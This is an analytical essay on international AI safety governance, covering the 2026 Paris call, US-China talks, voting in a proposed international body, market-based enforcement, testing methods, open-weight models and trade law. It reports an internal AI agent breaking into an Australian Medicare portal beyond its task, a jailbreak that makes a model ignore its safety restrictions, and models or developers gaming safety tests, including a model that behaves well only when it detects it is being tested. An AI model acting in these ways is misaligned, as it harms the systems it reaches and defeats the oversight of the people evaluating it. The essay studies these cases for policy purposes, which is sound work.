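On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron brought governments, researchers and AI companies together, partly by video. They agreed on a second declaration, known as the Paris call. This time companies signed alongside heads of government.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies as signatories, though the list was still being updated. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company on the Canadian list. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI appear on both lists.

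The table compares the September call at its launch with the Dutch government's list for the Paris call.

| Government | September call | Paris call |
|---|---|---|
| Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway | Signed | Signed |
| Britain, France, Japan, Sierra Leone | Did not sign | Signed |
| Australia, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain and nine others | Signed | Did not sign |
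| European Commission | Signed | Did not sign |
| China, India, United States | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The US Treasury Secretary attended the Paris meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), but the US was not among the signatories. BetaKit reports that Google and Meta did not sign either. This is awkward for Google, whose own plan depends on foreign governments trusting American tests.

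The commitments are more detailed than September's. Signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They also agreed to work towards common definitions of serious incidents. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to have a way of shutting down models within their control, even during training or internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

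Standard formats could be useful soon. If a British and a Japanese laboratory test the same model and get different results, they need to have described their tests in the same way to find out why. The signatories expect an existing network of public testing institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to help with this.

The parts that would demand the most of developers have more qualifications. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing arrangements, so a lab can argue that its current practice is enough. Everyone commits to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but a company has no such standards to comply with if its country's authorities have done neither. OpenAI and Anthropic are in roughly that position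 in the United States.

The French presidency's announcement mentioned no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Governments also differed over how uniform the rules should be. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchanges on risk assessment but stressed that countries could supervise models in different ways. Britain said it would put AI high on the agenda when it chairs the G20 in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China and India, which did not join either declaration.

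### The United States and China

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have been talking to each other instead. On 20 September, the day before the Finnish and Norwegian statement, their economic officials discussed creating a channel for AI concerns, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). After Trump met Xi Jinping later that week, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

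If an AI agent escaped from an American lab and attacked a Chinese hospital, a quick warning through a channel like this might persuade China that the attack was an accident. But the channel would not establish how developers in either country should test their models, and it gives other governments no say.

China has also proposed an international body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters, and President Xi Jinping promoted it to Asia-Pacific leaders that autumn. Chinese officials have presented it as a way to coordinate AI governance and share the technology with developing countries. The offer to share technology gives it an advantage in attracting members, because a government with no frontier developer may care more about getting AI than about how carefully others test it.

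Two rival bodies could still agree on some tests, since neither China nor the United States wants a model to help terrorists make a virus. But a developer might choose whichever body was easier to satisfy, and a country that faced trade restrictions from one could turn to the other for chips and models.

### Middle powers and their markets

LaForge and Orr think other countries should act without waiting for the United States or China. In an article for Project Syndicate, which PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises, they suggest that India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members make access to their combined markets depend on pre-release testing and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and a system for monitoring incidents. LaForge and Orr want a common plan in time for an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

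Combining markets matters because a lab can easily ignore a single country. Suppose an American lab has $40 billion in yearly revenue, $800 million of it from one middle power, and meeting that country's rules would cost $1 billion. The lab would do better to leave. If the same rules gave it access to a group of markets worth $10 billion, it would lose far more by leaving than by complying. By the earlier condition, C < p × L, it would obey if the group had more than a 10% chance of catching a breach.

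This is the most promising source of pressure on developers whose own governments will not act. But if the lab refused to comply, companies in Japan and Brazil would lose a tool that their American competitors still had, and each government would be tempted to make an exception. The group also does not exist yet. Of the countries outside the EU that LaForge and Orr name, only South Africa signed the September call at its launch and only Japan signed the Paris call.

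### Who would have a vote

A body that can shut a country's companies out of foreign markets needs voting rules that its members accept. Trager and colleagues leave open whether the IAIO should be a UN agency, an independent non-profit or a partnership between governments and private groups. They describe several ways to share power, each of which favours some parties over others.

With one vote per country, governments without frontier developers would have an overwhelming majority. The United States and China would probably refuse to let them decide which American and Chinese models are safe. Weighting votes by national income would avoid this problem, but the two countries produce more than two-fifths of the world's output, so together they could block any standard that needed a two-thirds majority. Consensus requires everyone to agree, but Trager and colleagues note that in practice it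 tends to give powerful states more influence.

One compromise is to follow the IAEA, which reserves some board seats for the countries with the most advanced nuclear technology and can change the list as others catch up. An AI body could do the same and fill the remaining seats with countries from each region. This seems the best of these options because it gives seats to the countries whose cooperation the body most needs, without making their membership permanent. But it would still give the most influence to the governments with the strongest interest in protecting their developers.

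Deciding what role to give companies is harder. They know more about frontier models than anyone else, and the Paris call could not have included promises about their internal systems without their participation. Some international health bodies, such as the vaccine alliance Gavi, have company representatives on their boards. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, divides its assembly into environmental, social and economic chambers with equal voting power, so commercial interests cannot control it alone.

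An AI body should keep companies off its board. The board that Trager and colleagues recommend has places for governments, technical experts and civil society, but does not mention developers. ICAO takes advice from technical panels, which lets it use the industry's knowledge without giving the industry a vote. A company like OpenAI can also lobby its own government, which would have a seat, so giving the company a vote would represent it twice. A minister who bans a popular product because of an international standard will also find it hard to defend the ban if the product's competitors voted for the standard.

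### Countries without frontier developers

Some signs suggest that countries without frontier developers would accept common rules. Kenya, Moldova, Latvia and South Africa signed the September call, and Sierra Leone signed the Paris one. A cyberattack or an engineered virus could reach these countries whether or not they had an AI industry. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that effective safeguards need international cooperation "because these risks cross borders" (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*).

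Countries give up nothing by signing a statement, however, and some clearly expect something in return for doing more. The September signatories insisted that oversight should not widen the gap between countries in access to AI, and that every region should have scientific capacity and trusted evaluation. Similarly, Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO or a separate organisation share safe AI technology.

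The IAIO's import bans would do little harm to a country with no AI exports. In the earlier example, if Z sold no AI abroad, its only loss from staying out would be $0.7 billion a year from a lack of chips. Joining would be worthwhile only if it cost less than that, which it probably would, because Z would have few developers to regulate and the IAIO could do much of the monitoring. But the threat of losing chips is a poor basis for consent, and some governments would see it as a way for rich countries to keep the technology to themselves.

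The least developed countries had little part in writing FATF's standards and struggle to meet them. An AI body could avoid the worst of this by giving these countries votes from the start and judging them on the risks they pose, so that a country with no large data centres would not need a regulator that can inspect one.

Trager and colleagues suggest that a small group of countries may have to start alone and let others join later. A small group can agree faster, and its members can trust one another with more sensitive information. But by the time countries such as Kenya or Sierra Leone joined, the founders would have settled the thresholds, the tests and probably the voting rules. The founders could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance to reopen the rules once membership reached a certain size, though the United States would be unlikely to join a body whose standards might soon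 change against its wishes.

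## Enforcing an AI safety standard across borders

A country can have a vote on an AI standard but little power over the developers that must follow it, because most of them are based abroad. Australia faced this problem in 2026, when one of OpenAI's agents got into a government health portal.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

As part of an internal test, OpenAI had asked an AI agent to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records,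 according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI discovered the breach around 11 August, while reviewing its agents' past activity after the attack on Hugging Face. It told Australia on 10 September. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the delay at 84 days, counting from 18 June, the American date of the breach. OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

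Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, received the notification by email at an address for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Australia's own systems had not detected the breach.

A legal reporting deadline would have helped only partly. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. If OpenAI had reported within 72 hours of discovering the breach, Australia would have heard by 14 August, 27 days earlier than it did. But OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that delay. Rules would also need to require developers to monitor their agents while the agents are working.

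### What Australian law could do

No Australian law required OpenAI to report its breach to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that such reporting was voluntary and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Australia has a criminal offence of unauthorised access to restricted data, and Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, wanted the government to prosecute. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), thought such offences were poorly suited to AI agents. An agent has no legal personality, so it can't hold the intention or knowledge that the offence requires. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company held them, which is very hard if it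 neither directed nor foresaw what the agent did.

An Australian government review suggested a new offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a company would commit the offence if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. A prosecutor could ask what precautions OpenAI took without having to prove what it intended. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024.

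Courts would still have to decide what counts as a reasonable step. Walsh suggested disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. That would have prevented the breach, but it would have made the agent useless for research on public websites. A more realistic standard might require the developer to limit which sites an agent can reach and to stop it when it tries to reach others.

### The rules Australia announced in November

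On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced mandatory rules for frontier developers that want to operate in Australia. The rules will form part of the Australian AI Standards, a wider plan that *AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton) had already announced. The government plans to introduce the bill in 2027.

Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists six duties. Developers would have to:

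- keep security controls in place throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards as technology changes

A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the country's AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The government has not said how large the penalties will be, which models the law will cover or what counts as "rapidly". The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where qualified evaluators would come from.

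A parliamentary committee later called for evaluators with "employee-like access" to work inside the labs, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). It also recommended that regulators not be allowed to use a company's mandatory report of potential unauthorised activity to penalise it, though they could still investigate independently. The reason is that a company that expects a fine for what it reports may look less carefully for incidents, which is similar to INPO's case for confidentiality at nuclear plants. The protection should not cover a company that reports late, or companies would have little reason to meet the deadline.

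### The EU's power over models sold in Europe

The European Union's AI Act already covers any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market, wherever the company is based, and most foreign developers must appoint a representative inside the EU. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties. They must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

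The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing one. The threshold is a tenth of the one in Thomas's and Google's American plans. CSIS finds that the EU's rules cover a wider range of models and dangers than those of any American state.

Most of these duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and order its developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict the model's sale or take it off the European market. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer that refuses to give the Commission access to a model risks the same fine.

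By early December these powers had been in force for only four months, and developers of models on sale before August 2025 had until August 2027 to comply. It is too early to judge the powers by their results. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, but Meta refused to sign it in 2025, so the Commission may have to assess Meta's models with less information.

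### How an American order reached users everywhere

The United States has no comparable law, yet it has taken the most drastic action of any government. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before any foreign national used its Fable 5 or Mythos 5 models. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026) reports that the government cited a jailbreak in Fable 5, a way to make the model ignore its safety restrictions. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was.

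Anthropic said the order effectively forced it to disable both models for all its customers, including Americans, though the order contained no instruction to turn them off. The phrase "any foreign national" includes people living in the United States, and a company selling access over the internet can't easily check the nationality of every user. A Chicago bank with one account, for example, might have employees from 30 countries.

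Customers in Melbourne and London lost access to the models because of a US order that no Australian or British regulator could lift. The US government needed no treaty because it had authority over the company that ran the models. Australia, which has many OpenAI customers but not OpenAI's headquarters, had learned of a breach of its own website only when OpenAI chose to report it.

The order was a poor way to enforce a standard because there was no agreed standard for Anthropic to meet. Two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress wrote to the Commerce Department asking what legal authority and technical criteria it had used. Anthropic argued that applying the same test across the industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Talks then turned to a common method of assessing future jailbreaks. Without such a method, the order may have given other developers more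 reason to stay on good terms with the government than to make safer models.

The episode also alarmed allies. Australia's prudential regulator, which supervises banks and insurers, said it showed the risk of relying on offshore AI providers (Maguire, 2026). The chair of the British parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, which published *Government must set out strategy to achieve sovereign AI capabilities*, warned that Britain could have its access cut off "at the whim of its partners". If these countries respond by building their own frontier models, a future American order will reach fewer users, and an international standard will have to cover more developers.

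| | European Union | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | AI Act | Export controls, as used in June 2026 | Bill planned for 2027 |
| Why it can reach the developer | The developer sells in the EU | The developer is American | The developer wants to operate in Australia |
| Strongest measure | Taking a model off the European market | Cutting off foreign users everywhere | "Significant penalties", amounts not set |
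| Main weakness | Can't stop sales elsewhere | Unclear criteria | Not yet law |

### What exclusion from a market costs a developer

Countries without authority over a developer's headquarters have to rely on what the developer would lose by leaving their markets. Suppose a developer earns $2 billion a year, 40% of it in countries that enforce a common standard. If it breaks the standard, there is a 50% chance that those countries will exclude it. Its expected loss is

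$2 billion × 0.40 × 0.50 = $400 million a year

Under the earlier condition, C < p × L, the developer gains by complying if compliance costs less than $400 million. The table shows how the result changes if compliance costs $100 million a year.

| Case | Revenue at risk | Chance of exclusion | Expected yearly loss | Does obeying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participating countries act together | $800 million | 50% | $400 million | Yes |
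| The countries hesitate to exclude a popular model | $800 million | 10% | $80 million | No |
| Only one small country acts | $40 million | 50% | $20 million | No |
| The developer publishes its weights and earns nothing there | $0 | 50% | Almost nothing | No |

A fine on the EU's scale would add little. Three per cent of $2 billion is $60 million, and a 50% chance of paying it is an expected cost of $30 million. In this example, the Commission's power to take a model off the market matters far more than its power to fine.

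The calculation overstates the loss somewhat, because a developer that leaves a market also saves the cost of serving it. The chance of exclusion depends on politics as well as detection, since a government with clear proof of a breach might still not want to take away a tool that millions of its voters use.

### Developers that a country cannot reach directly

A developer with no office or staff in a country can ignore that country's regulator, but it usually needs local companies to reach business customers. Thomas would put the obligation on those companies. Under his plan, cloud hosts, resellers and businesses that build products on a foreign model could not offer it in the United States unless the SRO had certified the American version. The regulator could act against the American company that supplied the model, so it would never need to collect a fine abroad.

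Thomas accepts that a determined person could still use an uncertified model through a foreign website, but argues that business use accounts for most of the volume and much of the risk. He is probably right about accidents, such as an agent that breaks into a system while doing a company's work. He is less convincing about deliberate misuse, because someone planning a biological attack is the sort of determined person who would get around the block.

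Foreign developers would have to follow the SRO's rules without a vote or a seat on its board. Thomas defends this by noting that foreign companies list shares on American exchanges under rules they had no part in writing. The comparison is fair, but the SEC also lets those companies use international accounting standards. A foreign AI developer would have no alternative until countries agreed to recognise one another's tests, which Thomas regards as the lasting solution. Even then, some countries could enforce the standard more strictly than others, as they do with accounting rules.

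### Secret tests

Some tests have to stay secret because publishing them would help people misuse a model. Thomas says foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, which is one of his reasons for keeping foreign companies out of the SRO. A Japanese developer whose model failed might therefore never learn which answers were dangerous. It could not fix the model properly or show that the testers had made a mistake, and it might suspect them of protecting its American rivals.

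Testers could publish what a test covers and what counts as a pass while keeping the questions secret, much as an exam board publishes a syllabus. A foreign developer could also have its home government's testing institute run the sensitive part. This arrangement should work between close allies, which already share intelligence. It is much less likely to work between the United States and China. Each government would probably test its own developers and ask the other to trust the results.

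### Tests that differ

Two regulators can test the same model and disagree. Suppose each gives it a set of hacking tasks and fails it if it completes more than half. The model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, and one regulator allows a single attempt at each task. The other allows ten and counts the task as complete if any attempt works. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is

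1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

The first regulator records a score of about 20% and passes the model, while the second records about 89% and fails it. Neither has made a mistake, because the first method measures how often the model succeeds in ordinary use and the second better reflects what a patient attacker could do.

Existing laws differ on whether anyone outside the company must test a model. CSIS found that a new Illinois law requires outside evaluation, while California and New York only ask developers to disclose whether they used it. The text of the EU's AI Act doesn't require outside evaluation. A British parliamentary committee heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

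The best remedy is for testing institutes to agree on methods before governments agree on penalties. The UK government announced that Britain's and Australia's institutes have signed a memorandum to develop international best practice for testing and to exchange staff. A common method would have to state how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and whether its safeguards are switched on. Governments could then interpret each other's results even if they set different pass marks.

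### Tests that a developer can game

A company can pass an official test with a product that breaks the rules, as Volkswagen did. Its software, installed in about 11 million diesel cars, detected when a car was being tested in a laboratory and reduced emissions until the test ended. University researchers exposed the higher emissions by measuring exhaust on the road.

An AI developer could do something similar by submitting a cautious version of a model and selling a less cautious one, or by giving foreign customers a version that the developer's home regulator never tested. Regulators can check for this as the emissions researchers did, by testing the product customers get. They could buy access through ordinary accounts after release, without telling the developer, and compare the model's answers with those from the official test. For models whose weights they hold, they can compare a digital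 fingerprint of the tested file with that of the file in use.

Testing wouldn't catch a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, no matter who runs the test. To catch such a model, regulators would need to examine records of real use, which are usually stored on the developer's servers in another country.

### Models used only inside a company

A test before release would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because OpenAI did not plan to release that agent in the form that caused it. A country can ban the sale of a foreign model fairly easily, but a sales ban has no effect on a model that nobody sells. The EU's AI Act has a related problem. Its duties apply to developers that place a model on the market, and lawyers can argue about how far those duties extend to a model that stays inside the company.

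A country can regulate AI systems that a foreign developer uses only internally by attaching conditions to the products the developer sells there. Australia could require OpenAI to monitor its internal agents and report their incidents as a condition of selling ChatGPT in the country. American drug regulation works similarly. The Food and Drug Administration has no authority over a factory in India, but it can block the factory's products from entering the United States if the owner refuses an inspection.

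Someone also has to see what happens inside the company, which the Australian committee's embedded evaluators would do. Piper Alderman reports that labs training models abroad might satisfy this requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. For OpenAI, this would probably mean American evaluators reporting to Australia. The arrangement protects American secrets, but it depends on the American government letting its staff share embarrassing findings about an American company.

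The British committee wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing and block releases. Britain could use those powers against a lab in London, but it could only threaten the British sales of a lab in San Francisco.

Employees may be the most likely source of information about internal breaches. Former staff told the British committee that contracts and financial pressure discourage people from raising concerns. But a British whistleblower law would not stop an employer in California from dismissing a whistleblower there. Such protection has to come mainly from the developer's home country. CSIS found it in most of the laws and proposals it compared, though not in New York's.

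### Open-weight models

An open-weight developer that earns nothing in a country has little reason to care about being excluded from it. Thomas would therefore regulate the companies that deploy its models. The supervisor could keep a registry of open-weight models that had passed its tests, and American businesses could offer only those. The public would pay for the first test, so that each business didn't have to repeat it. If a model failed, someone could submit a corrected version and pay for another test.

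Each business would also declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not altered the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous. The supervisor would write these rules, so the SRO's members, many of which compete with open-weight models, would have no say in them.

The registry shifts the incentive to comply to a company that could lose revenue. Suppose a hosting company earns $100 million a year from an unregistered model and has a 50% chance of losing that business if it keeps hosting the model. Its expected loss is $50 million, while switching its customers to a registered model costs $5 million. The company therefore switches them, even though the unregistered model's developer lost nothing by ignoring the rules.

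But the registry does little about people who download a model and run it themselves. They can remove its safeguards without declaring anything, and the British committee noted that some models can't be reliably recalled once they are widely copied. If a government finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can order the developer to fix it overnight, but with an open model it can only remove the model from the registry and warn people.

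The best time to act is therefore before a model is published, when only its developer and the developer's home government can do so. The EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some of its duties, but not those that pose a systemic risk. Reliably testing Chinese models, such as Moonshot's, before publication would need Beijing's cooperation, which gives other governments a strong reason to keep China involved in a common standard, even if China belongs to a rival group of states.

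Enforcement will probably fail to stop some dangerous open models. Governments can limit the damage without the developers' cooperation by fixing software weaknesses faster and by requiring companies that sell custom DNA to check what their customers order.

### Moving to a country with weaker rules

A developer that dislikes a standard might move its headquarters or its training to a country that doesn't apply it, but moving the headquarters achieves little if the rules depend on where a company sells. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance left China in 2017, moved through Japan and Malta, and for years would not name a headquarters. It still pleaded guilty in an American court in 2023 and agreed to pay more than $4.3 billion, because it had served American customers without following American law.

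Rules that depend on where a company trains its models are much easier to escape than rules that depend on where it operates. Australia's plans include both kinds. The safety duties would apply to any frontier developer that operates in the country, so a company could not avoid them by training its model in Singapore. But several of the parliamentary committee's copyright recommendations concern models trained in Australia, and AI companies already regard the country's copyright rules as a barrier to training there. A company could avoid those obligations by training abroad and selling the finished model to Australians.

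Moving could still help a developer hide how it uses its models internally, particularly in a country whose regulator asks few questions. But frontier training needs a large data centre, a lot of power and advanced chips, so the developer couldn't move quickly or secretly. Countries that supply chips could make sales conditional on the buyer accepting inspections, as Trager and colleagues' plan for licensed data centres would allow. That works only while no other supplier offers good enough chips without the condition.

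### What trade law allows

A country that excludes foreign models may also face a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lets governments set safety requirements for products, but they must not treat foreign products worse than similar domestic ones or restrict trade more than a legitimate aim requires. Governments must also take reasonable steps to make private standards bodies follow similar principles, so having an SRO set the requirements would not remove a government's obligations.

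If a government bases a safety requirement on an international standard, the agreement presumes that the requirement is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade. But the standard has to come from a body that all WTO members can join. In a 2012 dispute over American "dolphin-safe" labels on tuna, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a regional dolphin-protection agreement did not qualify, because countries could join only by invitation. A standard written by SAFA's three founding companies or a closed group of friendly governments would probably not qualify for the same reason.

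The agreement covers goods, but a model that customers use over the internet looks more like a service. A separate WTO agreement covers services, and a country's obligations under it depend partly on which industries it has agreed to open to foreign suppliers.

The closest precedent is a dispute over online gambling, in which Antigua complained that the United States had shut Antiguan gambling websites out of the American market. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the American laws were necessary to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them evenly, because another federal law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. An AI rule would have the same weakness if it blocked untested foreign models but let local developers skip the test. Australia's plan looks safer, if its threshold depends on a model's abilities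 or size rather than its developer's nationality.

After Antigua won its case, WTO arbitrators allowed it in 2007 to retaliate against $21 million of American trade a year, far too little to make the United States change its laws. The WTO's Appellate Body has lacked a quorum since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A government that loses a case can now stall the ruling by appealing to a body that can't hear it.

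For a country like Australia, American retaliation is a more serious threat than a WTO case. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered discriminatory. Most of the developers that Australia wants to regulate are American, and Cyprus Mail notes that Washington has already criticised Australia's ban on social media for children under 16. A government deciding whether to exclude OpenAI would have to consider how a tariff could hurt its farmers and manufacturers. Acting with other countries would give it some protection, because punishing a dozen trading partners would cost the United States more than punishing one.
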